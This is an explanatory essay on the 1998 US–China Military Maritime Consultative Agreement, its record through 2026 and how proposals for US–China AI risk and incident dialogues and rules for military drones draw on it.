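# The 1998 US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a Model for AI Talks

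## What did the two militaries agree to in 1998?

In the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), the US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense agreed to hold regular talks about safety at sea and in the air. The agreement comes up in debates about AI because the two governments are now setting up talks on AI risks, and they have 28 years of experience with the MMCA as a standing channel between rivals. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren's proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends an AI dialogue that adapts the MMCA's format.

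### Why the two militaries wanted a channel

Diplomats call this kind of arrangement a confidence-building measure, meaning a step such as notification, regular talks or agreed signals that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting weapons. In *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, the former Canadian naval officer David Griffiths (2010) distinguishes confidence building, which deals with intentions, from arms control, which deals with technical, countable capabilities. The term dates from Cold War negotiations in Europe in the 1970s, but the practice at sea is much older. In 1297 the king of England and the count of Flanders agreed that their ships would fly their sovereigns' coats of arms to avoid confusion.

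American and Chinese forces also needed to avoid confusion at sea. On 27 October 1994 the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk met a Chinese nuclear submarine in international waters in the Yellow Sea. The carrier sent an antisubmarine aircraft to drop sonar buoys and track it, and the American crew then found fighters watching them in turn, as Zalamea (1996) recounts in *Eagles and Dragons at Sea*. The encounter lasted until 29 October, and no shots were fired. China later warned Washington, through a US military official in Beijing, that its orders next time would be to shoot to kill, according to a Los Angeles Times report carried by The Moscow Times as *China's Blue-Water Navy Aggressive and Growing*. Less than two weeks before the encounter, the US defense secretary, William Perry, had been in Beijing trying to improve military cooperation, as Deseret News reported in *U.S. Carrier Clashed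 with Chinese N-Sub* (1994).

A larger confrontation followed in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. In December 1997 a Chinese naval officer asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, the US commander in the Pacific, what he had been thinking during the crisis. "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," Prueher replied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014).

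It is hard to say how much either episode drove the negotiations. The Pentagon was already planning confidence-building measures with China before the Taiwan crisis peaked in March 1996. *U.S. Expanding Military Exchanges With China* (DVIDS, 1995) reports a speech in which Joseph Nye, then an assistant secretary of defense, listed them among the coming year's activities. Negotiators initialed the MMCA in December 1997, the same month as Prueher's remark about the telephone. Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, General Chi Haotian, signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998.

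### Nine articles about meetings

The U.S. Department of Defense and China's defense ministry signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*. Nearly all of its nine articles set out how the two sides would hold meetings.

Under Article I, the two sides "shall encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" consultations that promote a common understanding of what their maritime and air forces do when operating in accordance with international law, including the principles in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The two countries already disagreed about which activities were lawful, and the agreement did not settle the question. The convention gives each coastal state an exclusive economic zone reaching up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States holds that foreign forces may operate and gather intelligence in that zone without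 permission, while China holds that it may restrict them.

Article II sets up three kinds of meeting:

- **Annual meetings** normally last two to three days, and the two countries take turns as host. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes officers who work at sea as well as officials from the defence and foreign ministries. The two sides settle the agenda by consensus beforehand, through defence attachés or other diplomatic channels.
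- **Working groups** of experts study topics that the delegations have chosen, again by consensus, and report to the annual meeting.
- **Special meetings** deal with a specific concern about activities at sea. They take place only if both sides agree to hold one.

The article also suggests discussing search and rescue, communications procedures for ships that meet, interpretation of the nautical rules of the road, and avoiding accidents at sea. These topics fit ships better than aircraft. The agreement covers both countries' air forces, but none of the topics deals with two aircraft meeting in flight.

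Under Article III, the heads of delegation sign a summary in English and Chinese of each annual meeting. Article IV keeps the details of the talks confidential "to foster a free exchange of views", but allows the two sides to release the agreed summary. Article V makes the duty to consult depend on each side's available funds. A side that cannot take part must notify the other in writing, but need not give a reason or propose another date. Article VI covers visas and customs. The remaining articles allow amendment by written agreement, leave disputes about the text to further consultation, and let either side end the agreement on three months' written notice.

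### What the text leaves out

The agreement doesn't say how a captain or pilot should behave near the other country's forces. Neither side has to report an incident to the other or meet after one, since a special meeting needs both to agree. A side that skips the annual meeting faces no penalty. The agreement also doesn't create a hotline. The two presidents got one in May 1998 and the defence ministries agreed to one in 2008, both under separate arrangements.

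Several of the missing provisions do appear in the MMCA, but only as topics for discussion. For example, it makes communications procedures between ships a suggested agenda item rather than an obligation. The Congressional Research Service sums up the result as an agreement "to talk about talking". That is a fair description of the text, although the negotiators could reply that regular talks were their goal. The preamble promises nothing beyond a "stable channel for consultations".

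### The 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union

The negotiators had another model available from the Cold War. During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly buzzed each other's ships, bumped hulls and staged mock attacks. In 1967, their warships collided on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The collisions left only dents and damaged guardrails, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, said future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons.

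The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). After two rounds of negotiation, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes the speed of the negotiations to the naval staffs who conducted them, who treated the matter as a practical one and kept it away from political attention.

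Its core is a list of rules, which Pedrozo (2012) describes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships must keep clear of one another and must not hinder the other side's formations, or its ships while they launch aircraft or refuel. A ship on surveillance must keep far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must take care when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft, and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each country must also give mariners and airmen advance warning of dangerous activities on the high seas.

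The MMCA borrowed the consultation procedures that accompanied these rules. The naval historian David Winkler, a consultant to the US delegation, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in December 2023 that the annual consultations, alternating hosts and confidentiality all followed the 1972 model. The MMCA did not adopt the signaling system that let American and Soviet captains tell each other their intentions.

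| | MMCA (1998) | Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Two defence ministries | Two governments |
| Rules for ships and aircraft | None | Keep clear, no mock attacks, no hindering of formations |
| Signals between ships | Suggested topic for talks | Required |
| Advance warning of dangerous activities | None | Required |
| Regular meetings | Annual, alternating hosts | Annual, alternating hosts |
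| After an incident | Special meeting, if both agree | Contact through naval attachés, then the annual review |
| Confidentiality | Details private, agreed summary can be released | Details private |

Griffiths adds that the MMCA is more diplomatic in tone and gives operational experts a smaller role. The text only partly supports this, since it requires a senior officer to lead each delegation and seagoing officers to be included. His stronger criticism is that an annual meeting is little help during an incident and that the MMCA has no provision for real-time communication between the crews involved.

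The 1972 agreement seems to have worked. Within two years incidents fell from about a hundred a year to forty, and in 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. The rules may not have been the only cause, because relations were also warming at the time. Richard Nixon was in Moscow for a summit when the navies signed.

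### Why Washington and Beijing chose consultation

The name was part of the reason on the American side. Winkler recalls that the US delegation did not want the phrase "incidents at sea" in the title, because its Cold War connotations did not suit the relationship Washington hoped to have with China. Randy Schriver, a Pentagon official for China in the Clinton years, later said that the MMCA would otherwise have been called an incidents at sea agreement. His comment makes the two kinds of agreement sound more alike than they are, since the MMCA dropped the rules as well as the name.

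New rules also looked less necessary in 1998 than in 1972, when the Americans and Soviets signed their agreement. The modern international regulations for preventing collisions were still being negotiated then. They took effect in 1977 and had been in force for two decades by 1998.

The evidence on Beijing's reasons is less direct. A 1999 Center for Naval Analyses study, as summarized by the Congressional Research Service, found the two countries' approaches to military contacts "diametrically opposed". The Americans worked from the bottom up, expecting contacts between lower-ranking officers to build understanding and eventually strategic agreement. Kaplan (1999), then US naval attaché in Beijing, describes this method in *China and U.S.* as a series of "measured steps". Chinese leaders wanted to agree on strategic questions before moving to practical activities. Both sides could sign a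 consultation agreement because it gave Washington regular contact between officers without requiring Beijing to accept operating rules before the larger questions were settled.

Disagreement over surveillance probably mattered too. A rule about how far a surveillance ship must stay from its target implies that the ship may be there. The Soviet Union could accept that because it had a global navy and wanted the same freedom. China objected to all American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, and signing such a rule could have looked like dropping that objection.

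### Would a US–Soviet style agreement have suited China?

While negotiating the MMCA, the State and Defense Departments rejected calls for an incidents at sea agreement with China, but the calls continued. Admiral Timothy Keating proposed such an agreement in 2007, before he took over the US Pacific Command. Retired Rear Admiral Eric McVadon proposed one in 2009, after Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships. He argued that it would provide rules and a safety valve, and could push China's top leaders to avoid collisions. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* took the same view that year and called the 1998 agreement inadequate.

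Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon during the MMCA negotiations, makes the fullest case against an agreement modelled on the Soviet one. He argues that it would treat China's navy as an equal when it was not, and would define the relationship in Cold War terms. It would also not cover many of the vessels involved, because it would apply only to navies, and most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies, and later from fishing and cargo boats. He doubts that China would follow new rules when it already breaks existing ones. He expects China to use the negotiations to demand that American forces keep a fixed distance from its territory, as a first step towards ending surveillance off its coast. Soviet negotiators also asked for fixed distances, between ships and aircraft, and the Americans refused.

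Pedrozo's worry about conferring undeserved status on China no longer applies. China had no aircraft carrier in service when Pedrozo wrote, but it now has the world's largest navy by number of ships. The point about civilian vessels still stands, though an agreement could be drafted to include them.

The remaining disagreement is about what causes the danger. If crews misread each other, then signals, rules and a quick way to talk should help. Schriver thinks that China is more interested in stopping American reconnaissance than in making it safe, and that the MMCA already offered a place to discuss incidents. On that view, China flies dangerously to apply pressure, and a rule against it would require Beijing to give up that pressure without getting anything in return.

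Griffiths has a good answer in the Black Sea incident of 1988. Two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed. Both sides' crews were following orders from the top, so there was no misunderstanding. The 1972 agreement still helped, because the captains could talk to each other during the confrontation and the admirals discussed it frankly at their annual meeting four months later. The two governments settled the legal question in 1989, when Moscow accepted the American position. But Pedrozo replies that the Soviets shared an American interest in free navigation that China does not. The case therefore supports Griffiths on how to handle a deliberate clash safely, and Pedrozo on what it takes to end the underlying dispute.

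The two militaries eventually wrote down rules of conduct in the 2014 Rules of Behavior, but confrontations continued. As a result, supporters of an incidents at sea agreement now ask for something different. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler accepts that the United States and China now have the mechanisms of the 1972 agreement, but argues that they were agreed at too low a level. The 1972 signatories acted for their heads of government, and the annual meetings continued when other military contacts stopped, apart from a six-month delay in 1985. The MMCA binds only two ministries, and China's leaders have repeatedly ordered theirs to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. A higher-level agreement would make breaking off contact more embarrassing, although leaders who can order a ministry to stop talking could presumably suspend their own agreement too.

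## Has the agreement made encounters at sea and in the air safer?

The MMCA has probably done little to make encounters safer. Dangerous encounters have become more common when relations between the two governments worsened and less common when they improved, and the talks have often stopped when relations were at their worst. But the talks have resumed after every break, and since 2014 they have given the two militaries a regular place to review agreed rules of conduct.

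| Date | Type | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Break | Beijing breaks off military contacts after NATO bombs its Belgrade embassy |
| 23 March 2001 | Incident | Chinese frigate orders the survey ship USNS Bowditch to leave |
| 1 April 2001 | Incident | Chinese fighter and US EP-3 collide near Hainan |
| September 2001 | Talks | Special meeting, Guam |
| 2007 | Gap | No meetings |
| February 2008 | Talks | Annual meeting, Qingdao |
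| 8 March 2009 | Incident | Chinese vessels obstruct USNS Impeccable |
| October 2010 | Talks | Meeting in Honolulu |
| November 2014 | Rules | Rules of Behavior, with an air annex in September 2015 |
| December 2020 | Break | PLA does not attend the online session |
| December 2021 | Talks | Online session |
| August 2022 | Break | Beijing suspends talks after Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan |
| 3 June 2023 | Incident | Chinese destroyer cuts across an American destroyer's bow |
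| April and November 2024 | Talks | Honolulu, then Qingdao |
| November 2025 | Talks | Hawaii, after a working group earlier in the year |
| May and November 2026 | Talks | Hawaii, then Shanghai |

The first break in contacts came sixteen months after the signing, when NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. Contacts recovered quickly, and Kan (2013), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, describes them as close again in 2000. In July 2000, less than a year before the collision near Hainan, Schriver, the former Pentagon official, called the MMCA a successful confidence-building measure.

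### The 2001 collision

On 23 March 2001 a Chinese frigate threatened the Bowditch, which was surveying the Yellow Sea, and ordered it to leave China's exclusive economic zone. On 1 April a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot ejected, but rescuers never found him. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held its crew for eleven days, as Pedrozo recounts.

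The US ambassador in Beijing was by then Joseph Prueher, the admiral who had wished in 1997 for a Chinese officer's telephone number. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the foreign ministry nor the PLA would answer or return his calls immediately after the collision. The service also concludes that the presidential hotline was of limited use.

Before the collision, the MMCA gave American officers a place to complain about how Chinese pilots were flying. Either side could also have asked for a special meeting about the Bowditch, but the other would have had to agree, and there was only a week to arrange one. Once the aircraft had collided, the agreement offered almost nothing. It didn't oblige anyone to pick up the telephone, and it contained no procedure for a damaged aircraft that had to land on the other side's territory, or for getting a crew home. The decisions were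 also now being made by people far senior to the officers who attended MMCA meetings. President Jiang Zemin took a hard line from the start, and the PLA's generals followed him.

Ordinary diplomacy ended the crisis. Prueher negotiated the crew's release, and China freed them after he delivered a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and about the landing without verbal clearance.

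After the collision, the two sides met under the MMCA, first at a special meeting in Guam in September, more than five months later, and then in a working group in Beijing in December. The talks are confidential, so it is hard to know what they achieved. Pedrozo, who gave legal advice during investigations under the MMCA, writes that Chinese pilots kept intercepting American aircraft frequently over the following decade but flew much more safely. The meetings may have contributed, but the death of a pilot and an eleven-day crisis would also have given both sides good reason to be careful. The improvement was not steady, since the Pentagon reported unusually close intercepts in 2010.

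### Years of drift, and the Impeccable

By early 2005 the talks had reached an impasse, and officials opened a separate policy dialogue to get around it. The first joint exercise under the MMCA, a search and rescue drill, took place in autumn 2006, after eight years of talks. The two sides then held no meetings for a year. When the annual meeting resumed in Qingdao in February 2008, the PLA wanted to amend the agreement and use the meetings to discuss policy differences. The Americans objected because they wanted to limit the meetings to operational safety.

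Meanwhile, confrontations at sea increasingly involved Chinese agencies that the MMCA did not cover. Pedrozo connects this to a change in China's legal arguments. In 2002 China passed a law claiming control over all surveying in its waters, and ships from its oceanographic agency took over from the navy in challenging American vessels. Around 2006 China began to cite its rights over marine resources and the environment, and patrol boats from its fisheries agency joined in. Neither agency answered to the defence ministry, the only Chinese body the MMCA binds.

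On 8 March 2009 five Chinese vessels confronted the Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. They were a navy intelligence ship, two government patrol vessels and two cargo ships, and the cargo ships carried out the dangerous manoeuvres. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable of the Impeccable's towed sonar, then stopped directly in front of it and forced it into an emergency halt. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, told reporters that he had not used the new hotline between the two countries' defence ministries. An American commander had used it in 2008 to discuss a much easier subject, earthquake relief.

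American officers brought a list of unsafe manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft to the MMCA meeting in Honolulu in October 2010. The Chinese delegation rejected the idea that an accident could happen. Safety experts had little to work on, because the delegation held that American operations created all the risk and that any new collision would therefore be the fault of the United States.

### Where the 2014 rules came from

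In November 2014 the two defence ministers signed the Rules of Behavior, a memorandum that reaffirmed the international conventions both countries had joined and set rules for ships that meet at sea. Under these rules, crews should avoid simulating attacks, for example by aiming guns or fire-control radars, a provision that goes back to the 1972 US–Soviet agreement. The annex on encounters between aircraft followed ten months later.

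Supporters of the MMCA can argue that sixteen years of talks led to these rules. Winkler's account for the U.S. Naval Institute gives this argument some support. He writes that the memorandum followed from "ongoing discussions by the MMCA working group", among other things, and that it named the MMCA as the framework for further work on the rules.

The sequence of events suggests a different main cause. At a summit in June 2013, President Xi Jinping proposed to President Obama that the two countries create two new working groups, one on advance notice of major military activities and one on rules of behavior. The defense ministers announced their agreement that August. The signals also came from outside the MMCA. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular gathering of the region's navies, had been discussing a code for unexpected encounters since 2000. China's navy blocked the code in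 September 2012, the same month the MMCA held an annual meeting, and accepted it in April 2014.

The two countries met under the MMCA for fifteen years without producing rules, then agreed on them within seventeen months of Xi's proposal. The decisive step was a political one by top leaders. The MMCA probably helped more modestly, because officers who had spent years arguing over incidents would have known what the rules had to cover.

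The MMCA's larger contribution came after the signing. U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015) reports that delegations met at the headquarters of the US air force in the Pacific two months after the air annex. The PLA sent mainly naval officers to MMCA meetings in 2010, but by 2021 its air force was also taking part. At every session from 2021 to 2026, the two sides reviewed how they were applying the rules. Without the MMCA, they would have had to create another body for these reviews.

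### Broken off and resumed

The PLA did not attend a three-day online session in December 2020. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a ‘No-Show’ for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020) quotes the American commander, Admiral Phil Davidson, calling this another example that "China does not honor its agreements". In Zhou's *Chinese, US militaries blame each other for PLA ‘no-show’ at virtual meeting*, a Chinese navy spokesman replied that China had proposed an agenda in November and that the Americans had tried to go ahead without agreeing on one.

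The public evidence doesn't show who was right. The MMCA requires both sides to agree on the agenda, so the Chinese complaint would be legitimate if the spokesman's account is accurate. Davidson also urged the PLA to treat the MMCA as "an operational safety dialogue", which suggests the two sides were repeating their 2008 argument about whether to discuss policy.

They met online a year later. The head of the American delegation called the MMCA "a guardrail for military encounters", according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021). Eight months after that meeting, in August 2022, Beijing cut off formal military channels, including the MMCA talks, in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. It agreed to restore them when Xi met President Biden in California in November 2023, and an MMCA working group met in Honolulu on 3–4 April 2024 (U.S.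 Indo-Pacific Command, 2024).

The best evidence that the MMCA can survive some political trouble comes from late 2024. The PLA turned down a meeting with the US defense secretary in November, and late in the year it ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The MMCA's annual meeting in Qingdao still took place in November. The U.S. Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), which reports these events, nonetheless concludes that China treats military talks as a way "to punish or reward the United States". That conclusion is consistent with the Qingdao meeting if Beijing regards refusing a minister as a mild rebuke and suspends working-level talks only over something it considers as serious as Pelosi's visit.

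After the November 2025 meeting in Hawaii, the Chinese navy announced that both sides agreed the MMCA had helped their forces interact more safely and avoid misjudgments, as CGTN reported in *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). The statement suggests some goodwill, but it is weak evidence of safety because the people who run the talks were assessing their own work.

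### What the intercept counts can show

The best-known figures come from the Pentagon, which released images and videos of 15 cases of dangerous Chinese flying near American aircraft on 17 October 2023, in *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos of Coercive and Risky PLA* (2023). The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023) reports more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, and about 100 more cases involving aircraft of allies and partners. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, said the two-year figure exceeded the total for the previous decade, according to the 315th Airlift Wing.

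In a summary of its *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024), the Pentagon reported fewer risky intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023 than in the two years before, but didn't say how many fewer.

These numbers are weak evidence of the agreement's effect, because there is no otherwise identical pair of rivals without an MMCA to compare with. Without the talks there might have been 300 risky intercepts, or the same 180. The Pentagon alone also decides which intercepts count as risky, and Chinese officers would probably describe many of them as a proper response to spying. The most serious problem is that political relations affect both the talks and the flying. When relations are bad, Beijing cancels meetings and its pilots fly more aggressively, so cancelled meetings would coincide with more risky intercepts even if the meetings had no effect.

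The rise in incidents began in autumn 2021, almost a year before Beijing suspended the talks, and continued after the December 2021 session. The fall came too early for the MMCA to explain it. KTVZ reported in *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off* that incidents had already dropped off by the end of 2023, but the MMCA did not meet again until the following April. The meeting between Biden and Xi in mid-November 2023 looks like a much better explanation than the April talks in Honolulu.

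The same Pentagon summary reports that Chinese forces kept making unsafe manoeuvres near American allies after reducing them around American aircraft. If Chinese crews had become better trained or more cautious, allied pilots should have noticed an improvement too. This difference is a further hint that the change came from a decision about relations with Washington.

### Two explanations of the danger

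US officials say Chinese crews cause the danger on orders. Ratner called the intercepts a "centralized campaign" to force a change in American operations. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the region, said he believed Chinese crews had been "directed to be more aggressive" in the hope that American and partner forces would leave. The sudden drop in these intercepts in late 2023 supports this account, since misunderstandings between pilots would not clear up within weeks of a summit.

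Beijing first asks why American forces operate near China at all. On 3 June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one (ASPI, *China’s unsafe behaviour against the US*). The next day China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why foreign ships and jets operated so close to China and told foreign militaries to "mind your own business" (Yeo, *China’s defense minister defends country’s response to ‘provocation’*, 2023). A Chinese research group recorded about 1,200 missions by large American reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2025 (Global Times, *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks*, 2026). Dividing the Pentagon's count of intercepts by this figure would not give a meaningful measure of danger, because the two counts cover different years and areas.

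The legal dispute over the exclusive economic zone underlies both accounts. China argues that surveillance there is a hostile act and so violates the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to use the sea for peaceful purposes. The United States argues that the convention gives a coastal state control over resources, scientific research and the environment in the zone, but leaves other countries the freedoms of the high seas, including military ones. Pedrozo, who defends the American reading, points out that the convention explicitly restricts intelligence gathering only for ships passing through the territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. He also quotes Tommy Koh, who presided over the conference that produced the convention. Koh acknowledged that the text is unclear on whether military activities are allowed in the zone, but recalled a "general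 understanding" that they were.

Both governments are in an awkward position. The United States relies on a convention it has never joined. China has sent its own ships into the American zones around Hawaii and Guam without asking permission. In 2014, one of them, an intelligence ship, watched a large naval exercise near Hawaii to which the Chinese navy had been invited.

The US side did not want to use MMCA meetings to settle this question. That choice had a real downside if Schriver is right that China would rather stop American reconnaissance than make it safer. Kurt Campbell, who had been responsible for Asia at both the Pentagon and the State Department, went further in 2014, arguing that China deters opponents by keeping them uncertain, so the deterrent works better the less American forces understand the PLA.

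### A channel that fails, or one that lasts?

Critics of the MMCA have the stronger case on crises. The agreement played no part in getting the EP-3's crew home, and it was suspended for most of the period in which the Pentagon recorded its highest number of risky intercepts. If one side can close a channel as a punishment, it will tend to do so when the other side needs the channel most.

The case for the MMCA rests on its use between crises. The format has survived changes of leadership in both countries, a fatal collision and several breaks, and each time the two militaries could resume talks without negotiating a new agreement. At these talks, officers can review specific encounters against written rules. This could prevent accidents, but there would be almost no public evidence that it had. The intercepts that worry the Pentagon most also do not seem to be accidental.

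The recent meetings are a weak test of the channel because relations have been good. The Shanghai session of 18–20 November 2026 overlapped with a meeting between Xi and President Trump in Shenzhen, and the Chinese navy presented the talks as a way to carry out what the two leaders had agreed, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Earlier that month, the two defence ministries also held the fourth meeting of a separate working group on crisis communication, which had failed in 2001 when Prueher's calls went unanswered.

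## What do proposals for AI talks take from the agreement?

Proposals for AI talks mainly borrow the MMCA's regular meetings on a narrow set of risks, attended by people who know the subject, and change much of the rest. Some copy the format for a new dialogue about AI, while others would extend the existing military talks to cover drones. Sceptics cite past breaks in contact as a reason to expect little from Beijing.

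Proposals for AI talks cite the MMCA less often than one might expect. Recent ones from the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment, two Washington think tanks, favour similar kinds of exchange but do not mention it.

### A new dialogue in the MMCA's format

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID), which the two governments would use to:

- develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
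- exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own AI governance
- establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

The two governments would introduce the dialogue in phases, and a coordinating group would run it. Subgroups similar to the MMCA's working groups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists to discuss both military and civilian matters.

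| | MMCA | AIRID |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | An admiral or general from each side | Representatives appointed by each government |
| Participants | Military officers, defence and foreign ministry officials | Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity representatives |
| Warning of an incident | No procedure | Agreed notification procedures |
| After an incident | Special meeting, if both sides agree | Consultation and review |

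AIRID would differ most from the MMCA in how the two sides handle incidents. It would add the notification procedures that the 1998 negotiators left out and make consultation after an incident a regular function. But if a government could refuse to consult, AIRID would have the same weakness as the MMCA's special meetings.

Godek and Elmgren would also change who leads the talks. They would follow the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a cabinet-level forum of the Obama years, in which each president appointed representatives to lead. This suits AI because no single ministry is in charge of it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese bodies with a stake in AI, including the foreign ministry and the PLA, and finds that neither government has a clear lead institution for evaluating advanced models.

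But senior leadership may make a dialogue easier to disrupt. Beijing's choices in late 2024 suggest that it might find a prominent AI dialogue more useful to cancel than a meeting of naval officers.

Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow, and both see practical or strategic value in taking part. The MMCA's history only partly supports this. Beijing has stopped attending when relations were bad, so regular meetings may be more a result of good relations than a cause of a lasting dialogue.

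A narrow scope can also make talks less valuable to one side. American officers kept the MMCA to operational safety, while Beijing's main concern was American surveillance. Export controls on advanced chips could be the equivalent concern in AI talks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Chinese delegation came to the first official AI talks, in 2024, hoping to get those controls lifted. Singer, a Carnegie fellow, thinks Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety commitments. That may be the right policy, but the two governments would then need to find something else they both want.

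A poll reported in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* independently supports keeping the agenda short. Experts who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and others working on unofficial AI safety talks, rated twelve possible topics. The veterans of official dialogues gave only two of them a better than even chance of productive talks, and one of those was nuclear risk. AIRID's list of functions is ambitious by that standard.

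### A smaller channel, run by civilians

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which predates the AIRID proposal, Elmgren and a colleague, Clarissa Koh, propose a simpler arrangement, a voluntary line for technical information about urgent incidents. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The line would not handle clearly hostile acts by either state. Officials would keep it working through routine exchanges between emergencies.

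Elmgren and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge because they think political shocks disrupt military channels more easily than civilian ones. The State Department could lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact point for AI developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI.

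The MMCA's suspensions show that military channels are fragile, but they don't show that civilian ones last longer. After Washington indicted Chinese hackers in 2014, China suspended a cybersecurity working group that the State Department led on the American side. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) mentions that suspension in a survey of crisis channels between the two countries. AIRID would also include military subgroups, which could expose part of it to the disruption that Elmgren and Koh hoped to avoid.

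### Extending the military talks to drones

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine captain, has the most detailed plan for using the existing military channel. He sets it out in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He expects armed drones that choose their own targets to spread at sea and in the air whatever diplomats do, so he prefers rules for safe encounters to a ban. He names the MMCA as one of the agreements that new rules could build on.

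The 2014 Rules of Behavior cover encounters between ships and aircraft, but they have gaps when a vessel or aircraft has no crew. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, finds that the definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the rules, crews should not point lasers at people, but there is no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The communication procedures may not work for a vessel that lacks the usual radio equipment. The annex on aircraft is ambiguous about how drones should avoid collisions.

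According to Freeman and McFarland, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return and then ignored them. Under the Rules of Behavior, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but that rule offers little protection if a drone doesn't count as a vessel.

Shugart recommends closing the gaps in stages. The United States and its allies would first declare that they will follow safety rules for their own uncrewed systems. American and Chinese officers would then negotiate minor changes through the existing maritime consultations. More ambitious measures could follow, such as agreed radio frequencies, a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, and a signal that a drone is out of control. Either side could suspend the measures, except the nuclear ban.

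He also wants rules that each side can check. An observer can see a drone's position, speed and markings, and can compare its broadcasts with other sensor data, but usually can't tell whether software or a distant operator is steering it. The rules would therefore apply to AI-controlled ships but would barely address AI itself. They could prevent some collisions, but neither military would learn from them whether the other's software was reliable.

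CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution tested the ideas in a tabletop exercise. The scenario was a South China Sea crisis six years in the future, in which the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines and both sides deployed large numbers of drones. The players concluded that Washington should adopt the new rules even if Beijing rejected or broke them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart's reasons are that American forces would probably program their drones to behave this way anyway, and that predictable behaviour by one side still reduces the risk.

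The exercise also suggested that the rules might fail in a serious crisis. No one dies when a drone is lost, so a government might deliberately use drones to confront its rival without starting a war. Shugart therefore expects the rules to help mainly in normal times, by making a crisis less likely to begin. That matches the MMCA's record. An exercise like this can reveal problems in a proposal, but it can't show whether the PLA would accept the rules.

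Even minor changes to the MMCA could be difficult to negotiate, as the PLA's attempt to amend it in 2008 showed. Amending the Rules of Behavior instead would leave the 1998 text unchanged, although Beijing could still ask for concessions on surveillance in return. Drones also create a new version of the problem with civilian vessels. Shugart notes that a commercial operator may run a drone for a navy, and that other countries cannot easily verify this.

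### Which AI incidents belong in a military channel?

Godek and Elmgren recommend a new dialogue as well as changes to the MMCA, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the defence telephone link, so that these existing channels can deal with military AI in the physical world. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), two other CNAS researchers, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, ask what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship hits the other's, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. These examples illustrate where the boundary between the existing channels and a new dialogue might lie. MMCA delegates could discuss the collision with few changes to their agenda, but they are the wrong people to investigate the cyberattack.

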